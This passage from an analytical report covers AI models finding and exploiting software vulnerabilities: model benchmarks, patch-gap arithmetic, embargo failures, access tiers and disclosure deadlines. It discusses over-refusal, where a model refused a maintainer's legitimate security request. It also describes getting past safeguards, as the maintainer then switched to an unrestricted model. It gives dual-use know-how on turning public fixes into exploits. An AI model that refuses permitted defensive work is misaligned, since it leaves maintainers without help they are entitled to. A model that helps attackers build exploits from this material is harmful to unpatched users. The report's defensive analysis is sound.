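The order of the searches also matters. Suppose two tools search the same version of a program. One finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m flaws are on both lists. The first tool has then found a share m/b of the second tool's flaws. If it also finds that share of all N flaws in the program,

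a/N = m/b, which gives N = ab/m.

If one tool finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is about 20 (10 × 8 / 4). Together the tools would have found 14, leaving six. The estimate assumes that the tools search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In curl, the maintainers fix one tool's findings before the next tool runs, so the lists can hardly overlap. Nobody can therefore use them to estimate how many flaws remain, or to tell which tool would have found more in the original code.

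Many vulnerabilities remained in curl. In early October, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, for the release due on 14 October. One was rated High, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg does not say who found them.

### Forty-five reports in one email

The curl project joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, and on 5 November it received an email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

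Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems, but only five (11%) described vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the dashboard's 94.2%, and the dashboard's definition of "valid" could cover many of curl's ordinary bugs too. The comparison is rough because OSS Scanner had rated 44 of the 45 Low, whereas the outside firms mostly review findings that Claude rates High or Critical. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Still, a 94% valid rate does not mean that 94% of findings need a security advisory.

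By Stenberg's count, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by then. Only 14 (17%) came from mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. A fuzzer with ASan would therefore not detect most of the flaws that people and AI tools are finding in curl.

### Telling a model where to look

In April, three companies tested whether cheaper or publicly available models could find the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The companies gave the models very different amounts of help, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

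Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that AISLE showed eight small or open models the faulty function from FreeBSD and told them where its input came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (pieces of text). The models did worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Only one fully explained it, and another called the code robust. Fort says this did not test whether the models could find flaws in a whole codebase.

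A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported the flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code. AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. At those rates, a model checking 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, would find the real flaw and raise about 666 false alarms. A newly repaired function probably looks more suspicious than most, so the true number would be lower, but a model that flags code this often hardly narrows the search.

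Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times for each flaw. No answer was fully correct. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, with two partly correct answers. Results improved sharply when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. Semgrep also criticises AISLE for describing the flaws to its models in advance, but Fort describes giving the models less help than that.

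The third company, Vidoc Security, used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* explains that the researchers chose the right file and the model divided it into parts. A separate agent then examined each part and could look at other files. Semgrep and Vidoc both tested Opus 4.6, so comparing their results for that model shows how much the set-up matters. The table counts the runs in which Opus 4.6's main finding at least partly identified the right flaw.

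| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file at once (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| The file, which the model split into parts (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Only the faulty function (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The prompts and tools also differed, so splitting the file may not explain the whole improvement. Opus 4.6 needed someone to choose the file, but Vidoc's result suggests that it did not need to be shown the function. Anthropic's procedure also assigns one file to each agent, but Anthropic has to pay to search all the other files too. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, so searching 1,000 files in the same way could cost up to $30,000. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. False alarms would add to the cost of review, but Vidoc does not report how many its agents raised.

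All three companies sell security tools, and each drew a conclusion that suits its product. AISLE and Vidoc stress the system around the model, and Semgrep recommends using conventional analysis to choose which code the model reads.

Only Vidoc tested flaws in TLS libraries. Both of its models found the certificate flaw in Botan in all three runs, but the instructions for Botan also named a second file that was useful for confirming the flaw. Neither model fully reproduced CVE-2026-5194, the wolfSSL flaw for which Anthropic says Mythos Preview built an exploit. In the closest run, the model found that the code never compared the digest's length with the expected one, but treated this as a possible crash and missed the danger of forged signatures. In Villa and colleagues' test with a different wolfSSL flaw, naming the file was also seldom enough for Claude Code to succeed.

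## Why the same work serves defenders and attackers

Vidoc Security reproduced several of Anthropic's findings with publicly available tools, which an attacker could also have used. Searching for protocol flaws is "dual-use" work, meaning that it can help people attack a library as well as defend it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Finding a flaw takes the same steps whatever the purpose.
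2. Maintainers want proof that a flaw is real, and the proof is part of an exploit.
3. A published fix shows where the flaw was.
4. A request to a model seldom reveals what the user intends.

### Finding a flaw

An attacker could follow Anthropic's search procedure unchanged, because OpenSSL's source code is public and no step depends on what happens to a flaw after it is found. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. Its skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. It would therefore probably be hard to build a model that is good at repairing TLS code but bad at attacking it.

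Separate searches also tend to find the same flaws. More than one person or team found at least 14 of 46 OpenSSL flaws before the fix came out. All of them reported what they found, so the overlap is only indirect evidence that attackers would find the same flaws.

The two sides do differ in how much they need to find. A defender wants every flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a library has n flaws, and a single search finds each of them with probability q. The maintainers search once and fix what they find. An attacker then runs an equally good search. For any one flaw, the chance that the maintainers miss it and the attacker finds it is q(1 − q), so the attacker finds at least one with probability

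1 − (1 − q(1 − q))ⁿ

If a library has ten flaws that are easy to find (q = 0.9) and the maintainers search once, an attacker who then searches once has a 61% chance of finding at least one flaw they missed. If the maintainers search three times, that chance falls below 1%, because they have removed nearly all the flaws. With ten hard flaws (q = 0.1), the chance is also 61% after one search by the maintainers, but it is still 53% after three, because most of the flaws remain.

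The formula assumes the searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, which lowers the attacker's chances. Using a different tool can raise those chances. For example, AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos and Codex Security had found nothing more.

### From reproducer to exploit

Maintainers receive many false reports, so they want evidence. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said that open-source developers don't necessarily need an exploit but do want a crash they can reproduce. They can also use it to check that their fix works. A reproducible crash isn't always essential, since the developers of wolfSSL and NSS fixed six findings that Anthropic had not reproduced.

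An attacker who has a reproducer for a memory-safety flaw usually still has to do most of the work of building an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two at Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They gave models recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel, and asked first for a crash and then for a working exploit.

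| Model | Firefox crashes (18 flaws) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (21 flaws) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 could crash Windows through 15 flaws but could not take control through any of them. Mythos Preview's Windows crashes cost about $120 each, and its exploits about $2,000 each.

Code that reproduces a certificate-checking flaw can be nearly the whole exploit. To demonstrate the flaw in Erlang's client, a tester needs a server that presents no certificate and a client that connects to it anyway. An attacker could use the same server to impersonate a real one. To demonstrate the Botan flaw, the tester needs a certificate that passes for a trusted root, which an attacker would also use. In both cases, the attacker would still have to get between the client and the real server. wolfSSL's digest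 flaw is a partial exception, because a test can show, without forging a certificate, that the library accepts a short digest.

Researchers who publish a reproducer without the exploit give users some protection against a memory-safety flaw but very little against most certificate-checking flaws.

Defenders sometimes need the exploit too. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD's file-sharing server let an attacker write past the end of a buffer on the stack. Carlini and colleagues say they might have thought, from the source code alone, that stack canaries made the flaw unexploitable. But FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with a certain type of buffer, and this function used another type. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at a predictable address, so an attacker did not have to work out where the code was. The team had asked for exploits to help decide which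 flaws to report first, and noticed these gaps in the defences only because the model attempted one.

The lack of an exploit can also delay a repair. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, one of PHP's two critical flaws first came up in a 2024 security audit. The developers disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software and knew of no way to exploit it to run code, and the work repeatedly stalled. Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, and the foundation says the reports it received made the full impact clear. Its security team then made fixing the problem its top priority.

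### What a published fix reveals

An attacker can compare a program before and after a security fix to see what changed and work out what was wrong. This technique, called patch diffing, works during the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when a particular device installs it.

Open-source projects often publish a fix before the vulnerability is announced. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVE records that link to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the developers had committed the fix before the CVE appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. About 70% of the fixes contained no test files, so an attacker could not copy a reproducer from them. An agent may not need a reproducer, since Xiao and colleagues gave the models the Firefox fixes without the maintainers' tests.

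In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight exploits in about 12 hours. The median time from the public fix to the Firefox release was 19 days. Attackers used to be much slower. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. But the Mythos Preview times are for the fastest successful attempt on each flaw, and the exploits worked on a stand-alone copy of the JavaScript engine. Attacking the whole browser would take more work.

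In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested real phones with publicly available models. Starting from 152 flaws in Linux, on which Android is based, they reproduced 38 on Android and built 17 exploits that worked with the normal defences on. Each exploit let an untrusted app gain higher privileges on the phone. The median exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. For the 17 flaws that led to exploits, the fix took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones.

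If a public fix takes D days to reach a device, and an attacker needs X days to build an exploit from it, the device is exposed for D − X days, or not at all if X is larger than D. The table compares a month of expert work with one day of agent work.

| Software | D | Exposure if X is 30 days | Exposure if X is 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 19 days | None | 18 days |
| Linux code on Pixel phones | 181 days | 151 days | 180 days |

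Agents can create a new period of danger for software that is updated quickly. Slowly updated devices were already exposed for months, so the extra 29 days matter less than the lower cost and skill required, which let more people exploit more flaws.

Broader figures on attacks do not isolate the effect of AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains that a negative number means exploitation began before the patch was available. Attackers who exploit a flaw that early did not learn about it from the patch. All of these figures predate Mythos Preview.

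A published fix for OpenSSL has already led to exploits for CVE-2025-15467, the high-severity flaw in its code for secure messages. In February 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quoted AISLE as saying that people had quickly developed exploits for it online. AISLE did not say there whether these people used AI or whether the exploits did more than crash a program.

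### Why devices get TLS fixes late

A fix for a TLS library has to go through many more steps to reach a router or a car than a browser. The manufacturer usually builds the library into the device's firmware, so the owner cannot update it separately. Someone at the manufacturer has to notice the advisory and work out whether the device uses the faulty feature. If the library came in a software kit from a chip supplier, the manufacturer may have to wait for the supplier first. Engineers may then have to adapt the fix to a version of the library that is several years old, retest the whole device and release new firmware, which the owner still has to install.

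Xiao and colleagues mention further obstacles for industrial, medical and other connected devices, including fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the vendor can change and guarantees of uninterrupted service. Some products no longer have a developer who supports them.

Linux has a similar supply chain. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), developers often take dozens of days to carry a security fix from the main version of Linux into the versions that people use, and they have overlooked some fixes for more than half a year. Other devices may take longer than the 181 days for Pixel phones, because Google updates those phones regularly.

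A flaw in certificate checking can also let an attacker impersonate the update server. If a device downloads its firmware over TLS and does not check a separate signature on the file, the attacker could then supply malicious firmware.

### Embargoes

Coordinated disclosure often involves an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a fix is ready. Embargoes are difficult in open-source projects because developers normally discuss and test changes in public.

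Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, argued in August 2026 that agents can turn public clues into exploits before a coordinated release. Willison (2026) quotes his main example in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. Developers shared a security patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes a website received requests probing for that kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy had considered it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two, because such attempts normally took a few days to appear.

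Madhavapeddy then tested the idea himself. Knowing only roughly what the flaw was about, he used his own agents to find the exploit and concluded that he could have used it well before the public patch (Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). He wants open-source projects to patch and release faster (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

The probes are suggestive, but automated scanners constantly send similar requests to public websites, so the timing could be a coincidence. His own experiment is stronger evidence. He is an expert and knew there was something to find, but an attacker who hears a rumour would also know that. In Semgrep's tests, Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD flaw only when it received the faulty function alone, which also shows how much a hint can help.

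An embargo can fail in the same way without any sign that AI was involved. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a Linux developer published a fix without saying it concerned security. A security researcher drew attention to the fix, and another person worked out the flaw, built an exploit and published it five days before the embargo was due to end.

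Some developers have stopped relying on secrecy for flaws that AI finds. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-sec mailing list, Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that he increasingly treated such flaws as already public. Tarreau leads the development of HAProxy, in which a researcher using Claude Code found a flaw. In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that several groups had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. An attacker with a similar model could have found it too. Bachmeyer wants maintainers to refuse any embargo that would slow the fix and to work in public instead.

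That advice works best for small fixes, such as a missing length check, which a maintainer can write and release in a day. The PHP developers had no finished fix to publish in August. They needed ten weeks, and the flaws stayed secret for most of that time even though OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits had all found them. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved wanted the patches and details published together because they knew how quickly models could build exploits.

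The embargo broke down in its last few days. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt that day but could not tell whether it would work on real systems. Rumours then spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. According to Greig, the PHP Foundation also publicly accused the software distributor Chainguard of breaking the embargo by publishing software containing the fix before the official release. Attackers could study the compiled fix while most users were still waiting for it.

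### What a request reveals

Anthropic's instruction to Mythos Preview was little more than a request to find a vulnerability. A TLS library maintainer or a criminal might type the same sentence. Requests to turn a fix into a reproducer are just as ambiguous. A company that has copied an OpenSSL fix into an older version needs a reproducer to test its work, and an attacker needs one to attack companies that have not installed the fix.

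A model's refusal can therefore hinder a defender. Willison reports that Claude Fable refused Madhavapeddy's request to investigate the OCaml flaw, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro and finished the work. The refusal delayed a maintainer, and an attacker could have made the same switch.

Intent is easier to judge from the steps that follow writing an exploit. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Someone who only wants to repair a library has no need to search the internet for devices that run it or to hide from their owners. Security testers sometimes perform these steps with the owner's permission, so a request for help with them may not be enough to establish intent. An AI company can learn more from a user's identity and account history, which is one reason for access programmes.

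### Who gains

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, mainly because of the history of fuzzing. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers also became a standard tool for defenders, and services such as OSS-Fuzz now protect much open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course after a dangerous transition, in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

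Comparing AI agents to fuzzers works well for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them. A fuzzer produces a crash, and an attacker then needs an expert to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview can write the exploit itself, which worried Cheng and colleagues more than its ability to find flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues also expect defences that merely make exploitation tedious to become weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

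Madhavapeddy and Bachmeyer give reasons to expect attackers to gain, at least in open-source software, where clues to a flaw are public before most users have the fix. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* warns that sorting through AI-written reports takes maintainers so long that it may delay patches. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. Willison quotes his estimate that about 75% of them contained something worth examining, so discarding them all would have left real flaws in place.

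PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, has defended both positions. Early in the year it argued that defenders finally had the advantage, because AI helped them patch faster and they could keep breaking attackers' chains of exploits. By July it was comparing open-source security to the work of Second World War codebreakers, who could not act on every German message without revealing that they had broken the code. Maintainers face a similar problem because they cannot fix public code without showing attackers what was wrong with it.

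Schneier reports that Microsoft patched 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record at the time, and about 972 in September. By then, over 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had signed an open letter warning that the time to patch was shrinking. Each patch protects the people who install it but gives attackers a clue they can use against everyone else, so patches can make companies that haven't installed them less safe.

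Defenders have some advantages over attackers, such as access to private source code and build systems. Microsoft, for example, can search its Schannel library more easily than an outsider can. But Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits from compiled programs, without the source code, so this advantage is smaller than it used to be. It hardly exists for OpenSSL and wolfSSL, because anyone can download their source code and build them.

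Defenders may also benefit from how well agents write fixes. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes PatchAgent, a system that repaired over 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities, and BountyBench, a benchmark on which leading agents were notably better at patching than at exploitation. That lead may not last, as Anthropic said of Opus 4.6 in March 2026, a month before it announced Mythos Preview. Writing the fix is also only one step in patching a flaw, and by November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported.

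A more lasting advantage is that maintainers can fix a flaw once for everyone. When OpenSSL's developers correct an error, every later copy of the library is free of it, and exploits for it stop working wherever people update. But many people may not update. Greig cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the patch.

Checking code before release avoids that problem. If a maintainer's agent finds a flaw in a proposed change, no user runs the faulty code, so there is no embargo to keep and no patch for an attacker to study. AISLE says its checks on proposed changes to OpenSSL have prevented several flaws from reaching users. The certificate flaw in Botan affected only version 3.11.0, and such a check might have caught it before the release. Maintainers can also cheaply repeat the search on each change, and the calculation for easy flaws suggests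 that repeating it is very effective.

Anthropic's expectation that defenders will gain is therefore plausible for new code and for browsers and online services that update quickly, but much less convincing for devices already in use. A router with a vulnerable version of wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its owner installs new firmware, while the models available to attackers keep improving. Some of these devices will never get an update, so for them the dangerous transition lasts until someone replaces them.

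## Limits on access and publication

A capable model helps a TLS library's maintainers most if they can use it before attackers can. AI companies have tried to give maintainers this head start by restricting who may use their strongest models and withholding the details of flaws until maintainers have had time to fix them.

### A head start for chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which limited access to Mythos Preview to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the full amount would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

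Early access to Mythos Preview led to fixes in TLS libraries. wolfSSL had been paying for tests with other models, but those tests missed the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so early access gave the company findings it could not have bought. Early access helped Botan less, because Vidoc Security found the same certificate flaw with publicly available models after choosing the right file for them.

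The head start was also short. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model not far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Five months is plenty of time to patch Firefox, but too little to patch many phones, routers and cars.

By late May, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, reports over 129,000 validated findings by October. Neither number measures how much safer anyone became. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

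Selecting partners also leaves other defenders out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Quartz reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this rule. In August, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter asking technology companies to open AI defences to operators of critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026).

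Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages. Maintainers of important open-source projects can now get free scans from OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl 45 reports, without access to the model. The scans help small projects find flaws, but Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

### Verified users and refusals

By default, AI companies block many requests to find or reproduce flaws, and they relax the limits for people whose identity they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work.

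Checking identity helps a filter block fewer legitimate users without letting through many more attackers. As a rough example, suppose one in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 from attackers and 4,995 from legitimate users, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Loosening the filter for everyone would let more attackers through. Loosening it only for verified users would mostly avoid this, provided that few attackers pass the identity check.

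OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes automated identity checks for individuals and a separate route for organisations. According to The Decoder, the programme had three levels by May: the public model, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security, which makes it harder for a thief to use a verified account.

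In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its own programme for verified users, which also has three levels. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, says that "Defense Access", which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, is open to individual researchers, while "Red Team Access", for penetration testing, is open only to organisations. Glasswing members move to the third level, "Specialized Access". Higher levels have fewer blocks and stricter security requirements.

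These levels partly address the complaint that refusals hinder legitimate testers. The Decoder gives the example of a researcher who has to reproduce a known flaw to patch it. An Anthropic product manager acknowledged to Axios that the company had been deliberately conservative when it launched Claude Fable 5, and that some legitimate security work would suffer. Verification helps people who apply in advance, but it is less useful to a maintainer like Madhavapeddy, who switched to a Chinese model after a refusal during an emergency.

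Restricting Red Team Access to organisations could also hinder TLS research. An independent researcher may need the same permissions as a penetration tester to prove a certificate-checking flaw to a library's maintainers, because the proof can also be used as an exploit.

Monitoring is the other main safeguard. An AI company that keeps records of requests can look for patterns of misuse that no single request reveals, and Anthropic requires data retention for its programme. But a security team's requests may describe unfixed flaws, so the records would be valuable to a thief. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system for businesses in September that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention.

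Anthropic also offers some customers a model's findings without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Security, a scanner that uses Mythos 5 to search a customer's own code and returns a description of each flaw with a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. An attacker who had only the description would still have to do most of the work if the flaw were a memory error, but less if it were a missing certificate check.

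There is little public evidence that any of these safeguards stop attackers. A count of blocked requests would not show whether they do, because someone refused by one company can try another model.

### Who can use such models now

By autumn 2026, most people could use a model about as capable as Mythos Preview in some form, but usually with its cyber abilities restricted.

| Model | Who can use it | Main limit |
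|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Safeguards block most cyber work |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Users whom Anthropic has verified | Blocks depend on the level of access |
| Mythos 5 in Claude Security | Business customers | Returns only findings and fixes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anyone, in its default version | OpenAI restricts the version with the strongest cyber abilities |
| GLM-5.3 (somewhat less capable) | Anyone with enough computing power | Its developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies |

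The most serious objection to access limits, based on the last row, is that they bind only the users of closed models. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the two companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of their open competitors, and that researchers and start-ups consider broad access essential for competition and science. Critics can also cite Madhavapeddy's switch to DeepSeek's model.

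Open models limit how long a head start lasts, but it can still be useful. Anthropic presented Glasswing from the beginning as a way to act before such abilities spread, and attackers can't exploit a flaw that maintainers and users have fixed by then. The value of the head start therefore depends on how quickly maintainers and users patch.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its policy was to report a flaw to the maintainers once outside reviewers had confirmed it, and to give them 90 days to fix it. After they released a patch, Anthropic generally waited another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. Carlini and colleagues therefore promised to publish the details of their findings no later than 135 days after reporting them.

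Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from November, shortens these periods for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Before | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for High and Critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Wait before involving an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
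| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The normal maximum wait for full details of a serious flaw falls from 135 days to 60. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maintainers are making progress. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for flaws that require a change to an RFC, such as the ambiguity that Ang and colleagues found in the QUIC specification. The deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

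Anthropic gives two reasons for the change: models can now help write fixes, and separate searchers increasingly find the same flaw. OpenSSL's advisories support the second reason, since at least 30% of the flaws in four of them had more than one finder before the fix came out. Suppose that 30% is the chance that someone else finds a flaw within 90 days, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance within d days is then

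1 − 0.7^(d/90)

which is 11% for 30 days. If maintainers always met the deadline, the shorter one would cut the risk by almost two thirds.

But maintainers will sometimes miss a 30-day deadline, and publication then reveals an unpatched flaw to everyone. Suppose that a share f of flaws is still unfixed after 30 days, and that maintainers would have fixed all of them by day 90. Outsiders then know about a share f + 0.11(1 − f) of flaws before the fix with the 30-day deadline, and 0.30 with the 90-day deadline. The 30-day deadline is better only if f is below about 21%, so maintainers would have to fix roughly four flaws in five within a month. By November they had patched 12% of everything Anthropic had reported, although many of those reports were recent. The calculation also treats discovery by one other person as equal to publication, but publication is usually much worse.

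Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, is moving more slowly towards the same deadline. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will shorten this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Software makers had told the team that a sudden change would expose users while they were still improving their processes. They also feared that they would have to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones, and that some companies would give up on deadlines they could not meet.

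The two policies differ on whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Anthropic is keeping a wait, while Project Zero has abolished its 30-day one because attackers can now work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately and the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero's reasoning seems stronger for OpenSSL or wolfSSL, where anyone can read the change in the source code. A wait still keeps a ready-made explanation from less capable attackers, but users cannot rely on it for protection.

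By default, OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing flaws because it says complex ones may require longer cooperation with developers. This puts less pressure on maintainers, but also gives them one less reason to fix flaws quickly.

Publication deadlines have an effect only if the company that sets them keeps to them. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings on Anthropic's ledger that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic admitted that some High and Critical flaws were still overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

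### Proving that a finding existed

Keeping flaws secret makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims. Anthropic partly addresses this with a hash commitment. It writes a document m describing the flaw and publishes only its hash, c = H(m). Months later it publishes m, and anyone can check whether the document has changed by calculating H(m) and comparing the result with c.

This works because a good hash function has two properties. Nobody can feasibly recover the document m from its hash c, so the hash does not reveal the flaw. Anthropic also cannot feasibly write a second document with the same hash, so it cannot change its description after seeing how the maintainers fixed the problem.

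Anthropic uses the hash function SHA-3-512. The hashed document includes the project, the version and location of the faulty code, the severity ratings, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of any demonstration code. Anthropic specifies the exact format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, because changing a single character would change the hash. According to Anthropic, the ledger had 7,349 entries by November.

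A match between a text and its hash shows that the text existed when the hash appeared, but not that the finding was correct or that a model made it without help. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or first listed the hash. To establish a date independently, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time.

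A company could also commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by leaving every hash on the ledger and marking those it withdraws, so outsiders can at least count them.

### Weaknesses that no patch can fix

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. These are not errors in any library's code. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. They have told the US government but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

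When wolfSSL restored its missing digest check, each client was safe as soon as it was updated, with no change to the servers it connected to. If the signature algorithm itself is weak, updating one side is not enough, because both ends of a connection have to switch to a different algorithm.

In TLS, key agreement is the easier part of such a migration. A client can offer a key share for a new method alongside the old one, and a server that supports the new method can choose it. Certificates take more work because certificate authorities need new keys, browsers and devices have to be updated to trust those keys, and websites need new certificates. Clients then have to stop accepting the old signatures. Until they do, an attacker who can forge an old-style certificate can impersonate even a server that has switched. If the weakness is in key agreement, migration also doesn't protect traffic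 that someone has already recorded.

The replacements are "post-quantum" algorithms, which the US standards institute NIST chose because they should resist quantum computers. The two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these algorithms. The dates below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) and *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026).

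| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| Early February 2027 | Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, starts offering quantum-resistant certificates |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' keys that use the algorithm ECDSA P-256 |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems |
| 2027 | Cloudflare completes its move, previously due in 2029 |
| From 2027 | New commercial products for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms |
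| End of 2030 | Operators of those systems phase out equipment that cannot |

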